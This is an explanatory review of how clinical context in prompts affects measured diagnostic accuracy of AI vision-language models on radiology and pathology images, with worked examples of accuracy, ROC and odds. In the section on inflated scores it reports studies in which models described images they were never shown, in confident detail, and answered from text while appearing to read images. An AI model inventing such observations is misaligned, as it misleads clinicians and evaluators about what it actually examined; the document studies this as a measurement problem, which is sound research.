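# Does clinical context in the prompt inflate measured AI performance? Evidence from radiologists, pathologists and AI models

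## Images, accompanying information and how diagnostic accuracy is scored

Radiologists diagnose disease from X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound images, and pathologists diagnose it from thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Both usually know something about the patient before they look, such as an age, a symptom, the organ the tissue came from, or sometimes another doctor's guess at the diagnosis. "Context" means any such information that comes with an image.

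Vision-language models, AI models that take images and text and answer in text, can now attempt the same work. Researchers who test them differ in how much context they put in the prompt, and this choice can greatly affect the results. Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram (2026), in *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, tested ChatGPT 5.0 on scanned slides of animal tumours. The model gave the right diagnosis in 5.7% of cases from the slide alone and in 28.6% when the prompt also described the animal and named the organ. It may have read the slide better because the text indicated what to look for, or weighed the image findings against the clinical facts as a doctor would. It may also have guessed a common tumour from the text and hardly used the slide.

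### What doctors receive with an image

A radiology examination begins with a request, in which the referring doctor gives the reason for imaging after examining the patient. This goes either to the radiographer who takes the images or to the radiologist, who then chooses how to take them, and in both cases the radiologist can consult it while reading the images. The request may include the current problem, other and earlier illnesses, medications, allergies, a suspected diagnosis and a question to answer, according to *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020), a review of 20 studies. The American College of Radiology, in its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, asks referrers for relevant signs and symptoms. It also includes comparison with earlier examinations, where available, in the radiologist's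 report, so old images and reports are context too.

Tissue reaches the pathologist with a similar form. In the United States, the test-request standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires laboratories to ask for the patient's sex, the age or date of birth, the source of the specimen where appropriate, and any other information needed to interpret the test. *Guidelines for Clinicians and Pathologists on Performing Skin Biopsies* (Chergui, Redpath and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed form for suspected squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, with fields for the size of the lesion, previous treatments, the result of any earlier biopsy and whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. Knowing about immunosuppression can legitimately change the diagnosis. This cancer can look harmless under the microscope in immunosuppressed patients, so a pathologist who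 knows of the condition will diagnose cancer on weaker visual evidence.

Real request forms often leave out much of the clinical history. *A Quality Improvement Intervention to Enhance Documentation on Histopathology Request Forms* audited 250 pathology forms. All of them gave the patient's age and gender, but none gave a complete clinical history. Only 8 gave the presenting complaint, and 119 named the tissue. *Assessing, Advising, and Advancing the Filling Practices of the Radiology Request Form*, a review of African studies, reports a similar pattern in radiology. Referrers usually fill in the name, age and requested examination, and in the median study 96% of forms gave the patient's sex. A test may therefore not reflect practice if it supplies either a full, tidy history or no information at all.

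### How a model receives the same things

A model receives clinical context as text in the prompt. *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test built from 211 published brain and spine imaging cases, opens its prompt with "Clinical history:" and the patient's story, and attaches the images separately. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) used a prompt that introduced a patient with possible neonatal jaundice, gave the serum level of bilirubin, the pigment that turns the skin yellow (for example, 3.9 mg/dL), and then asked the model to choose an answer.

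In pathology, a whole-slide image is a complete microscope slide scanned at high resolution, which makes it far too large for a general-purpose model to process at once in full detail. One solution is an agent, an AI model that works in steps. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple agent that starts with the question and a thumbnail of the slide about 1,000 pixels long. At each step it chooses a rectangle to enlarge, receives that crop and writes down its reasoning, and it answers after at most 20 steps. In *DDx-TRACE*, the model similarly starts with the history alone and may request up to six imaging studies before giving its final answer. Context can therefore affect an agent's work well before the diagnosis, by influencing which part of the slide it enlarges or which scan it requests.

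### Which kinds of context lie closest to the answer

An age gives away less than a written description of the tumour. From the most distant to the closest, the usual kinds of context run as follows:

1. Demographics, meaning age and sex. The veterinary equivalent is signalment: an animal's species, breed, age, sex and neuter status. These facts make some diseases likelier than others but exclude few.
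2. The organ. This removes every disease that does not occur there, which can shorten the list of candidates a lot.
3. Symptoms and test results, which narrow the list to diseases that could produce them.
4. A suspected or earlier diagnosis. Now the text names a candidate, and a reader could repeat it without looking at the image at all.
5. A morphological description, an expert's written account of what the tissue looks like, without the diagnosis. The expert has already done the looking. Aubreville and colleagues note that their descriptions contained "all features required to infer the diagnosis".

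This order is rough. A suspected diagnosis is closer to the answer than any description if it is correct, but leads away from it if it is wrong. How close a piece of information is to the answer also depends on the question. In one task, Buckley and colleagues had slides sorted into 30 types of cancer. Many cancer types are specific to one organ, so naming the organ would nearly give the answer. A bilirubin level is just as close when the question is about jaundice.

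### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. It is the easiest measure to understand, but it is also easy to score well on without diagnostic skill. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. The finding was present in 1,102 cases and absent in 750. The table compares a reader who always answers Yes with an invented reader who looks at the images but sometimes misses a finding and sometimes reports one that is absent.

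| | Present, answers Yes | Present, answers No | Absent, answers Yes | Absent, answers No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says Yes | 1,102 | 0 | 750 | 0 |
| Invented reader | 827 | 275 | 300 | 450 |

The reader who always says Yes, without looking at any X-rays, is right 1,102 times out of 1,852, an accuracy of 59.5%. The invented reader is right 827 + 450 = 1,277 times, or 69.0%. Judged by accuracy alone, the invented reader seems only modestly better.

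Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding that the reader marks Yes, which is 100% for the constant answer and 827 / 1,102 = 75% for the invented reader. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding that the reader marks No, which is 0% for the constant answer and 450 / 750 = 60% for the invented reader. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, so the constant answer scores 50% and the invented reader scores 67.5%. Any constant answer scores exactly 50%, whatever the mix of cases. Every answer from LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, was Yes, and it scored 59.7% on accuracy and 50.0% on balanced accuracy.

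With more than two possible answers, balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct within each category, and the score expected from guessing falls as the number of categories rises. In the 30-cancer task, guessing would score about 3.3%. SlideChat, a model trained specifically on pathology slides, scored 3.3%. GPT-5 working as an agent scored 32.3%, which is about ten times chance but would be poor for a pathologist.

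Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how readily a reader calls a case diseased. A reader who hears that a patient is at high risk may call more cases diseased, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. This is a threshold shift if the reader has become no better at telling diseased cases from healthy ones. That ability is called discrimination, and it does not depend on how readily the reader calls a case diseased.

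To measure discrimination, researchers often ask for a rating, say from 1 (surely healthy) to 5 (surely diseased), instead of a Yes or No. They first count only the 5s as Yes, then the 4s and 5s, and so on down the scale. Each cut-off gives one sensitivity and one specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, across all the cut-offs. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. If three diseased cases get ratings of 5, 4 and 2, and three healthy cases get 3, 2 and 1, there are nine pairs. The diseased case's rating is higher in seven, tied in one and lower in one, so the area is 7.5 / 9, or 0.83. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The area would still be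 0.83 if the reader grew more suspicious and raised every rating by the same amount.

None of these measures fits a free-text diagnosis very well, because such an answer can be partly right. *DDx-TRACE* therefore grades each answer from 0 to 3 against criteria for that case, then rescales the grade to between 0 and 1. When the correct diagnosis is a stroke on both sides of the inner medulla, part of the brainstem, an answer must include all of those details to get 3. An answer that leaves out "bilateral" gets 2, and "brainstem infarct" gets 1. Another AI model grades the answers, using criteria that physicians reviewed.

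### Scores with and without the image

A test can present the same cases in up to three ways, and each gives a score. The image-only score is accuracy when the reader or model gets the image and the question but no context. The no-image control is the opposite: context and question, no image. The third is the ordinary score with both. Two differences follow from these:

- context gain = score with image and context − image-only score
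- image gain = score with image and context − no-image control

In *DDx-TRACE*, a selection of models averaged a diagnosis score of 0.26 with only the history and 0.39 when they could also request images, an image gain of 0.13. Showing the models all the images at once raised the score to 0.42 and the image gain to 0.16. Adding experts' written findings to the images the models requested raised the score from 0.39 to 0.58, a gain of 0.19, compared with 0.13 from adding the requested images to the history. The context gain can't be calculated because every setting in the benchmark includes the history.

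The two gains do not divide a score into an image part and a text part. A model might score 60% from images alone, 60% from context alone and 65% from both. Each gain is then only 5 points, even though either source alone gives nearly the full score, because the model solves mostly the same cases with each. Another model might score 30%, 30% and 80%. Each gain is then 50 points, and the model's success depends mostly on having both sources together.

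A score is inflated when it is higher than the ability it is taken to measure, though people tend to use the word for any score that context has raised. Whether a score is inflated therefore depends on what it is used to claim. Suppose a model scores 40% on images alone and 60% with the history added. The 60% is a fair measure of how often the model diagnoses patients correctly from an image and a request form. It is a suspect measure of how well the model reads images, although the history may have improved the reading itself by indicating where to look. The context gain is 20 points in each case, so it cannot prove inflation by itself.

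Better performance with clinical history in the prompt does not prove that a model used the history well. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) tested 12 openly available vision-language models and found that just mentioning a brain scan in the prompt shifted their predictions. The largest gains went to small models whose answers from text alone had been close to degenerate. Guidance for reviewers of diagnostic studies also calls for fixing the claim first. Reviewers using QUADAS-3, a bias checklist released in February 2026 and presented on the University of Bristol's website, define the ideal accuracy trial for their question before they judge any real one.

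### Who decides what the correct answer is

All of these scores compare answers with a reference standard, a diagnosis assumed to be correct. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) point out in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that reference standards are rarely perfect. One of their examples is a study of chest CT for COVID-19 that used a single PCR test as the reference and found a specificity of only 25%. PCR can miss early infections, so some of the CT scans counted as false alarms may have been correct.

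Another problem is incorporation bias, which occurs when the information under test helped to decide the reference diagnosis. Pavlou and colleagues illustrate it with a study of X-rays and CT for detecting a blockage in a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate. The neurosurgeons had looked at those same X-rays and CT scans before deciding, so some of the agreement between the scans and the reference was built in.

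Clinical history can play the same role. Suppose a panel of doctors labels chest X-rays with faint, ambiguous shadows and calls the doubtful ones pneumonia whenever the patient had a fever. A reader who knows about the fever will match the panel more often, including in cases where the panel was wrong. This raises both the score with context and the score in the no-image control, while the image-only score stays the same. Part of the gain from context therefore comes from how the panel chose its labels, and it would appear for human readers as well as for models.

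This is hard to rule out in the tests that researchers use. The reference answer in *DDx-TRACE* is the final diagnosis of the published case, and the physicians who wrote up the case knew the history. Many chest X-ray tests take their labels from reports, which radiologists normally write with the request form at hand. This doesn't mean the labels are wrong. Using the history is usually the best way to reach the right diagnosis, and a label made without it may be less accurate.

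Researchers outside AI have long faced this trade-off. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the plan for a study of two scans for inflammatory bowel disease, states that letting the expert panel see the scans under test can make them look more accurate than they are, while withholding them can lead the panel to the wrong diagnosis. *The REFER (REFer for EchocaRdiogram) protocol*, which tests a rule for diagnosing heart failure from four items such as ankle swelling and a past heart attack, addresses this with a staged procedure. The panel first decides without those items, then sees them and states whether they change its decision, so that readers can check how much the reference diagnosis depends on them. *METRIC* states that staging would take too much time and staff for a study of its size.

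Sometimes the better remedy is to narrow the claim. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, considers models whose reference is an expert's reading of the same X-ray the model sees. According to the review, this reference is adequate for claiming that a model finds dark areas around tooth roots on X-rays, but not for claiming that it detects apical periodontitis, because the expert's reading of that X-ray cannot independently show who has the disease.

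## Two AI agents and a pathologist reading 35 veterinary tumour slides

Aubreville, Donovan and Bertram's January 2026 study varied the context given to AI agents and to a human expert on the same slides. The 35 cases came from a veterinary teaching collection. The agents were ChatGPT 5.0 in agent mode and Surfer, made by the company H. Both can operate a website on their own, so the researchers gave them a web-based slide viewer and asked them to explore each slide, describe the tissue and propose a diagnosis. This demands more of a model than Buckley and colleagues' set-up, because the agent has to operate the viewer itself.

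The study's code repository, DeepMicroscopy's *Errare algorithmicum est*, has an example prompt for each of three conditions. The agent received only the slide in the first, the slide with the signalment and organ in the second, and a morphological description without the slide in the third. One board-certified pathologist graded all the answers. Another read the slides under the first two conditions as a human baseline.

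| | Slide alone | Slide, signalment and organ | Description, no slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.0 | 2 of 35, 5.7% (2–19%) | 10 of 35, 28.6% (16–45%) | 24 of 35, 68.6% (52–81%) |
| Surfer | 1 of 35, 2.9% (1–15%) | 3 of 35, 8.6% (3–22%) | 24 of 35, 68.6% (52–81%) |
| Pathologist | 30 of 35, 85.7% (71–94%) | 31 of 35, 88.6% (74–95%) | no reading |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts alone by Wilson's method. They are wide, but the pathologist's lead is much larger. With context, ChatGPT's interval ends at 45% and the pathologist's starts at 74%.

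Context probably did help ChatGPT, which rose from 2 correct answers to 10. The slides were the same in both conditions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed and in which direction. If ChatGPT kept its two original successes, eight answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way. A split that lopsided would occur 0.8% of the time if context made no difference. In the worst case, ChatGPT lost both original successes and gained ten new ones, and the figure is 3.9%. Surfer's gain of two slides and the pathologist's gain of one could both easily be chance.

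This calculation treats the 35 answers as independent, which they may not be. The demonstration videos in the repository show the agents reading three cases in one session, so one answer could have influenced the next.

The description condition suggests that the agents did so badly on slides mostly because they failed to extract the findings. When an expert had already put the findings into words, both agents named the tumour in 24 of 35 cases, so they knew enough pathology for most of them. Both still missed 11 cases, so extracting the findings was not the only problem.

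### Whether context helped ChatGPT more than the pathologist

ChatGPT gained 23 percentage points from the signalment and organ, and the pathologist gained 3. The pathologist had made only five errors on the slides alone, so could have gained at most 14 points. The difference in gains therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT relied on context about eight times as much. Two other ways of measuring the same change give different results.

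| | ChatGPT 5.0 | Pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 22.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Errors corrected (net) | 8 of 33, 24% | 1 of 5, 20% |
| Odds ratio | 6.6 | 1.3 |

The two readers look nearly the same by the share of errors corrected, but ChatGPT's improvement is again larger by the odds ratio. Odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. ChatGPT's odds rose from 2/33 to 10/25, a factor of 6.6, and the pathologist's rose from 30/5 to 31/4, a factor of 1.3.

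These scales measure different things, and none is the single correct one. Percentage points show how many more patients would get the right diagnosis. The share of errors corrected accounts for how much room each reader had to improve. Odds are a natural scale for evidence because, in Bayesian reasoning, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the same factor whatever the starting odds, though this argument applies only loosely to the odds that a reader is right.

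There are too few slides for the choice of scale to settle much. The 95% interval for the share of errors corrected is 13–41% for ChatGPT and 4–62% for the pathologist. For the odds ratio, an approximate calculation that treats the two rounds as separate samples gives 1.3 to 33 for ChatGPT and 0.3 to 5.3 for the pathologist. The apparent difference in odds ratios amounts to about three slides, because the pathologist would have scored about 34 of 35, rather than 31, if their odds had also risen 6.6-fold.

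The study therefore shows that signalment and organ raised ChatGPT's score and the pathologist hardly needed them for these cases. It can't show that context generally helps models more than experts.

### Fewer wrong descriptions of the tissue

The grading also covered 455 descriptions of individual tissue features, 13 per case. With the slide alone, 336 (74%) were wrong. When the prompt also gave the signalment and organ, 270 (59%) were wrong, about two fewer per case.

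The agent may have seen more, but better guessing would produce the same fall. Knowing that the tissue is skin, for example, could help the agent recognise the normal layers and notice what doesn't belong. It could also help the agent guess. Mast cell tumours are common in the skin of dogs, and their textbook appearance is round cells with granules. An agent that reads "dog, skin" and guesses a mast cell tumour can report round cells with granules without having seen any, and it will often be right. Aubreville and colleagues remark that the agents named tumours common for the species and organ. This fits the guessing explanation, though a careful reader would often name common tumours too.

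A better test would use features that the diagnosis doesn't predict, such as the amount of dead tissue, which varies from one mast cell tumour to the next. If context also improved the descriptions of these features, the more plausible explanation would be that the agents had examined the slides better. The total of 455 includes both kinds of feature.

### What the design leaves open

The biggest gap is that no agent received the signalment and organ without the slide, so nobody knows how many of its 10 correct answers ChatGPT would have given from that text alone. The description condition can't serve as a no-image control because the description already contains the visual findings.

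The human baseline comes from one pathologist, who read every slide twice. Remembering the first reading could have raised the second score or made the pathologist less willing to change an answer. Another pathologist might have scored lower on the first reading and improved more on the second.

Teaching cases also tend to be characteristic examples of a disease. This probably helped the pathologist score 86% without any context, which left little room for improvement. Routine work includes tumours that look alike under the microscope, where the species, age or site may settle the diagnosis. The pathologist's small gain from context may therefore reflect the selection of cases more than how experts use context.

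Finally, the agents often missed the relevant areas of the slide. Their scores were therefore low both because they operated the viewer badly and because they misread tissue that was on the screen. The 5.7% doesn't measure only how well ChatGPT 5.0 recognises a tumour.

### Later agents and the context they received

GIANT, an agent from Buckley and colleagues, avoids some of the viewer problems. It receives the slide, the question and any answer options, but no patient information. The researchers tested it on MultiPathQA, their collection of 934 questions about 868 slides, and had GPT-5 answer the same questions from the text alone.

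| Task | Questions | GPT-5, text only | GPT-5 exploring the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer type, 30 options | 221 | 2.3% | 32.3% |
| Organ of healthy tissue, 20 options | 191 | 6.2% | 54.1% |
| Prostate cancer grade, 6 options | 197 | 5.3% | 23.4% |
| SlideBench, questions generated from pathology reports | 197 | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| ExpertVQA, questions by two pathologists | 128 | 45.3% | 57.0% |

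The first three rows are balanced accuracy and the last two are ordinary accuracy. The slide clearly matters for cancer type and organ. For prostate grade, the 18-point gap overstates the agent's skill, because giving the same grade every time would score 16.7% and the agent beat that by less than 7 points. On SlideBench, GPT-5 got more than half of the questions right without a slide, and the 4 points it gained with one are within the margin of error. So even without clinical history, a prompt can reveal a lot about the answer through the wording of the question and the options.

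GIANT's score of 32.3% without patient information is hard to compare with ChatGPT's 5.7% in the study by Aubreville and colleagues. GIANT picked from a list of 30 human cancers, whereas the veterinary agents had to name the tumour themselves.

Choosing where to look added only 5.8 percentage points to GIANT's accuracy on cancer type, which fell from 32.3% to 26.5% when Buckley and colleagues replaced its chosen views with random ones. TITAN, a specialised slide classifier, scored 88.8% on the same task, so the slides contained much information that GPT-5 did not extract. A pathologist who reviewed 28 of the agent's written reasoning traces found that it sometimes fixed on an early hypothesis and reinterpreted contrary findings to fit. Naming the species and organ in the prompt could suggest such a hypothesis before the agent views the slide.

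Newer general-purpose models recognise cancers much better. Ge and Qiu (2026), in *One state, many questions*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a thumbnail and six enlarged tiles from each slide, and it chose the right cancer type out of 32 in 65.9% of cases. Always naming the most common type would score 12%. The 65.9% is ordinary accuracy and GIANT's 32.3% is balanced accuracy, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large to be explained by the difference in metric. The 2026 veterinary results therefore come from an older generation of models.

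Both models still do poorly on detailed questions. Ge and Qiu also asked them 189 questions about 29 breast cancer slides, on details such as tumour grade and whether cancer had invaded the vessels. When the models chose their own views of the slides, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.8% and GPT-6 Sol 58.7%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 67%.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *JevNavAgent*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as slide-exploring agents on 351 breast cancer questions. They first removed questions that depended on facts the tissue can't show, such as the patient's age. Sol scored 49.9% and Terra 46.4%, after about three views per slide. A far smaller model, trained for the task by the researchers, scored 48.4% while looking at random places. The GPT agents also stopped early when they searched lymph nodes for cancer. They classified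 45–50% of 129 slides correctly, although calling every slide cancer-free would have been correct for 80 (62%).

*EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as PathAgentBench, scores each step of reading a slide separately. One task resembles the description condition of the veterinary study. The model receives the organ and three findings that a pathologist wrote at increasing magnification, with no image, and picks one of four answers. The best models scored just over 93%, and pathologists scored 96.6%. When models instead had to match an image to the right written finding, the best scored 63.5% and pathologists 93.6%. Here too, models came close to experts when an expert had already described the tissue, but fell far behind when they had to interpret it themselves.

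Locating a region was even harder for the models. Liao and colleagues gave them a description of a region and asked them to draw a box around it. They scored each box by its overlap with the pathologist's box, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. No model averaged above 0.09. At the two higher magnifications, choosing the middle of the permitted area scored 0.25 to 0.28.

In another task, models searched breast slides for tumour without being given a description. The best one, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52.2% of the tumour tiles at low magnification, 18.5% at medium and 2.0% at high. The search rules let the model keep only a few tiles at each step, which limited how many tumour tiles it could find at high magnification. On a subset of the slides, a perfect scorer under the same rules would have found 3.0% at high magnification, compared with Gemini's 2.2%.

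Training can improve an agent's choice of views. *Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026) had pathologists diagnose cases from views chosen in different ways. They were right in 89.7% of cases with the views from a pathologist's own route through the slide, 82.9% with those of the paper's specially trained agent, 50.9% with those of an earlier agent and 34.3% with random views. An agent can therefore learn to find most of what an expert needs, but making the diagnosis is a separate skill.

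These agent tests mostly leave out clinical history, so they can't measure how much it would add. Two other studies are closer to the veterinary condition that provided signalment and organ. *DALPHIN* (2026) compared AI assistants with pathologists and gave no clinical context beyond the type of tissue. OpenAI's GPT model scored below pathologists at every level of expertise, while PathChat, an assistant built for pathology, came close to the experts. So the gap between models and experts in the veterinary study may depend heavily on which model is used.

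*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of naming the organ. Each of its 436 human teaching cases had several microscope images selected by pathologists, so the models didn't have to search a slide. The prompt usually included one line naming the site of the specimen. Each question offered ten diagnoses, and a model got credit only if it was right in all ten orderings of the options, which makes lucky guesses rare. Removing the line about the site lowered the scores of 25 of the 28 openly available models, by up to 9.4 points. Keeping only the most magnified image lowered scores by at most 7.1 points, and some models improved slightly.

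## Three views of what a score obtained with context measures

ChatGPT 5.0 did better on the veterinary slides when the prompt also gave the signalment and organ. Researchers disagree about whether scores with or without such context better measure a model's ability. Some hold that context inflates the score, because people take the score as evidence of image reading when the text may have supplied the answer. Others hold that context is part of the task, so a test without it understates how useful a model would be. A third view is that neither score is enough, and a test must show what the image adds once the context is known. These views partly concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to.

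### The case that context inflates scores

This argument has three premises:

1. People read a high score on an image test as evidence that the model reads images well.
2. The text can supply the answer without the image.
3. Neither the answer nor the model's explanation reveals which of the two it used.

If all three are true, a high score with context is weak evidence of image reading.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) documents the first premise. Developers report accuracy on image benchmarks, readers infer visual understanding from it, and some papers claim that a model outperforms human experts.

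The usual source for the second premise is *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which predates the GIANT paper. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, did better on a medical journal's picture quiz from the text alone than from the image alone. The paper's summary is that such models "read" better than they "see". Asadi and colleagues found the same weakness in the tests used for the leading models of late 2025, where the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were missing.

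The third premise is the least obvious. An explanation full of visual detail doesn't prove that the model used the image. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they had not supplied, the models often described them anyway, in detail and without any sign of doubt, which the researchers call a mirage. These descriptions looked like those the models gave for real images. The paper hypothesizes that training rewards the right answer however the model reaches it, and that general knowledge is often the easiest way to reach it.

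The argument doesn't require that models ignore images, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. That makes the argument hard to refute but limits what it can show. A model that can answer from the text may still use the image when it has one, just as a radiologist who could guess the diagnosis from the request form still looks at the X-ray. The premises therefore give a reason to doubt the score but don't show how much to discount it. The first premise also doesn't apply if a developer claims only that the model diagnoses patients from an image and a request form.

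### Counting the history twice

An older argument for reading tests blind, meaning without the patient's history, is that it prevents double counting. The doctor who orders a scan already knows the history. If the radiologist's report also reflects it, the doctor counts the same facts twice when combining the report with the history.

We can calculate the size of the error with odds and likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Multiplying the odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds once the finding is known. Suppose one patient in five has the disease (odds of 1 to 4), the history has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the image has a likelihood ratio of 6.

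| Evidence counted | Odds of disease | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| History | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| History and image | 18 to 4 | 82% |
| History, image and history again | 54 to 4 | 93% |

The right answer is 82%. The error arises when the radiologist, who knows the history, writes a report that reflects both the history and the image, with a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 6 = 18. The doctor assumes this ratio reflects the image alone and applies it to odds of 3 to 4, which already include the history. Among 100 such patients, 18 don't have the disease, but the doctor expects only 7.

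A model that bases its answer only on the text would cause a worse problem. Suppose its answer repeats what the history suggests, with a likelihood ratio of 3. The doctor treats this as new evidence and raises their estimate from 43% to 69%, although the answer contains no information from the image. The model could still score well in a test that supplied the history.

Forensic science has a similar dispute. An examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may be more likely to report a fingerprint match, and the court will then treat the match as evidence in addition to the confession that may have influenced it. Thompson's *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (2011) starts from the concern that knowing about the case biases examiners. Gebharter (2026) discusses the "double-counting fallacy" while analysing a rule about which information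 experts should use.

Blind reading is one remedy. Another is for the doctor to treat the report as the final probability and not add the history again. HealthManagement (2014), a trade magazine, argues that radiologists can give a correct probability after the test only if they know the probability before it. Its example is a poor-quality CT scan with a faint sign of bleeding around the brain. If the patient has no complaints, bleeding is very unlikely, and a radiologist who doesn't know this can't judge the sign properly.

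This remedy requires the doctor to know what the report already includes, but real diagnosis is rarely that explicit. A teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco describes clinical diagnosis as based on intuitive estimates of probability, and doctors' estimates vary widely even when they read the same case description. It would be hard for a doctor to remove the influence of the history from a report that reads only "suspicious for cancer".

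The calculation also assumes that the history and the image are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it, which is often untrue. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (Weisenthal and Chowdhry, 2025) gives the example of a blood clot in the leg. Doctors estimate the probability of a clot from signs such as swelling, then update it with the published accuracy of ultrasound. But worse clots cause more swelling and are probably easier to see on ultrasound, so the published average may be wrong for a patient with a badly swollen leg.

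The error can go either way. If the image is more informative in patients with this history and its ratio is 8, the probability in the example is 86% instead of 82%. If the image mostly repeats information already in the history, its ratio might be only 3, and the probability is 69%. A doctor who multiplies by 6 in that case partly counts the same evidence twice, even if the radiologist read the image blind.

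The double-counting argument is therefore a good reason to state what a report includes, but it doesn't show that a score obtained with context is inflated. Using the history once is correct, and the 82% depends on doing so.

### The case that context belongs to the task

The opposing view starts from clinical practice, where pathologists and radiologists diagnose from an image and whatever else they know about the patient. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, tested PathChat with and without the patient's age, sex, clinical history and radiology findings, which they added to "closely mimic a real-world diagnostic workflow". PathChat improved with this information and did much worse when it had no image. They conclude that it uses both.

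Some images don't contain enough information to determine a diagnosis. Hart (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence in pathology* that the same pattern under the microscope can be a harmless reaction in one patient and a tumour in another. If a pattern is harmless in 70% of the patients who have it and cancerous in 30%, and only the history separates them, the best possible reader of the image will call every case harmless and be right 70% of the time. The errors in the other 30% come from the missing history, not from a failure to read the image well.

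The highest achievable score on an image-only test can therefore be below 100%, and a score near that maximum would look worse than it is. The maximum is usually unknown, but on the veterinary slides it was at least 86%, the pathologist's score without context. Missing context can't explain most of ChatGPT's failure there, though it could matter much more in a test made up of ambiguous cases.

Hart uses this reasoning to propose "Contextual Literacy", the first of five criteria in his framework for judging AI tools in pathology. A tool meets it by accepting clinical data, adjusting the probabilities of diagnoses accordingly and warning the user when important information is missing. The other four criteria concern the pathologist's responsibility for the diagnosis, whether the tool resolves uncertainty, how easily users can check its output, and whether it is worth the cost and effort.

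The justification is that a tool that hasn't seen the clinical history adds to the pathologist's mental effort. People can hold only about four items in working memory, and a pathologist with a difficult lymphoma may already be weighing the tissue pattern, special stains, genetic findings and clinical history. The pathologist must then also work out how the history would change the tool's answer. Hart cites a series in which up to 40% of AI alerts came from reactive changes or artefacts that a pathologist aware of the context would dismiss.

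This evidence is less convincing than the principle. The false alarms include ones caused by crushed tissue and slices cut at an angle, which a pathologist can often recognise from the slide alone. These errors may therefore reflect the tools' poor reading of images more than their lack of a clinical history. The framework is also a synthesis of published cases, and Hart notes that no randomised trial has tested whether using it improves results.

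His main example shows that context can be essential to a diagnosis and also nearly give it away. PathChat was given an image of an abnormal growth of lymphoid cells with the note "post-transplant patient", and it gave more weight to post-transplant lymphoproliferative disorder than to ordinary lymphoma. This adjustment is right, and no image can replace the note, since the diagnosis applies only to transplant patients. But the note also contains half the name of the disease, and a model could produce the rest without using the slide.

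Context in a test must also resemble what a model would receive in use. In the PathChat test, a pathologist wrote the clinical context for each question, and it may have been more complete than a typical request form. The EQUATOR Network's reporting guidance, *Information available to performers or readers of the index test*, describes the opposite problem, in which a reader with too little information may do worse than in practice.

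### The analogy between experts and models

Much of the appeal of including context comes from a comparison with doctors. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Hart set it out formally, but both describe a model's use of context as resembling a pathologist's. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts diagnose more accurately when they know the history.
2. Their gain is legitimate.
3. Models gain in the same way.
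4. Therefore the models' gain is legitimate too.

The first premise is generally well supported. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed studies in which the same people read the same tests both ways. Clinical information improved accuracy overall, and no study found a significant loss. The improvement was smaller with real clinical information than with information researchers had made up, which is another reason to be careful with histories written for a test.

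The second premise has two justifications. One is that the history correctly changes the probability of disease before the reader looks. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* quotes researchers who offer this as the likely explanation for radiologists' gains. The radiologist may see the same shadow either way, but the history gives a reason to interpret it differently.

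The other justification is that the history helps the radiologist see. Chilcote (1990), in *Clinical history and visual assessment of diagnostic tests in radiology*, compares an ambiguous X-ray to the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. Many people see only the vase until someone mentions the faces. In the studies he cites, history mostly increased true positives without increasing false positives. This counts against a threshold shift alone, which would normally raise both.

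The third premise is much less certain. One argument for it is that a model that has learned which diseases are common in which patients has something like a doctor's prior knowledge. Buckley and colleagues accept that radiologists and pathologists also exploit text. Even if models gain more from context than doctors do, that wouldn't prove they use it differently. Chilcote describes a comparison in which orthopaedic surgeons relied much more on the history than radiologists did to find fractures. Weaker human readers can also rely more on context, and a weak model might do so for the same reasons.

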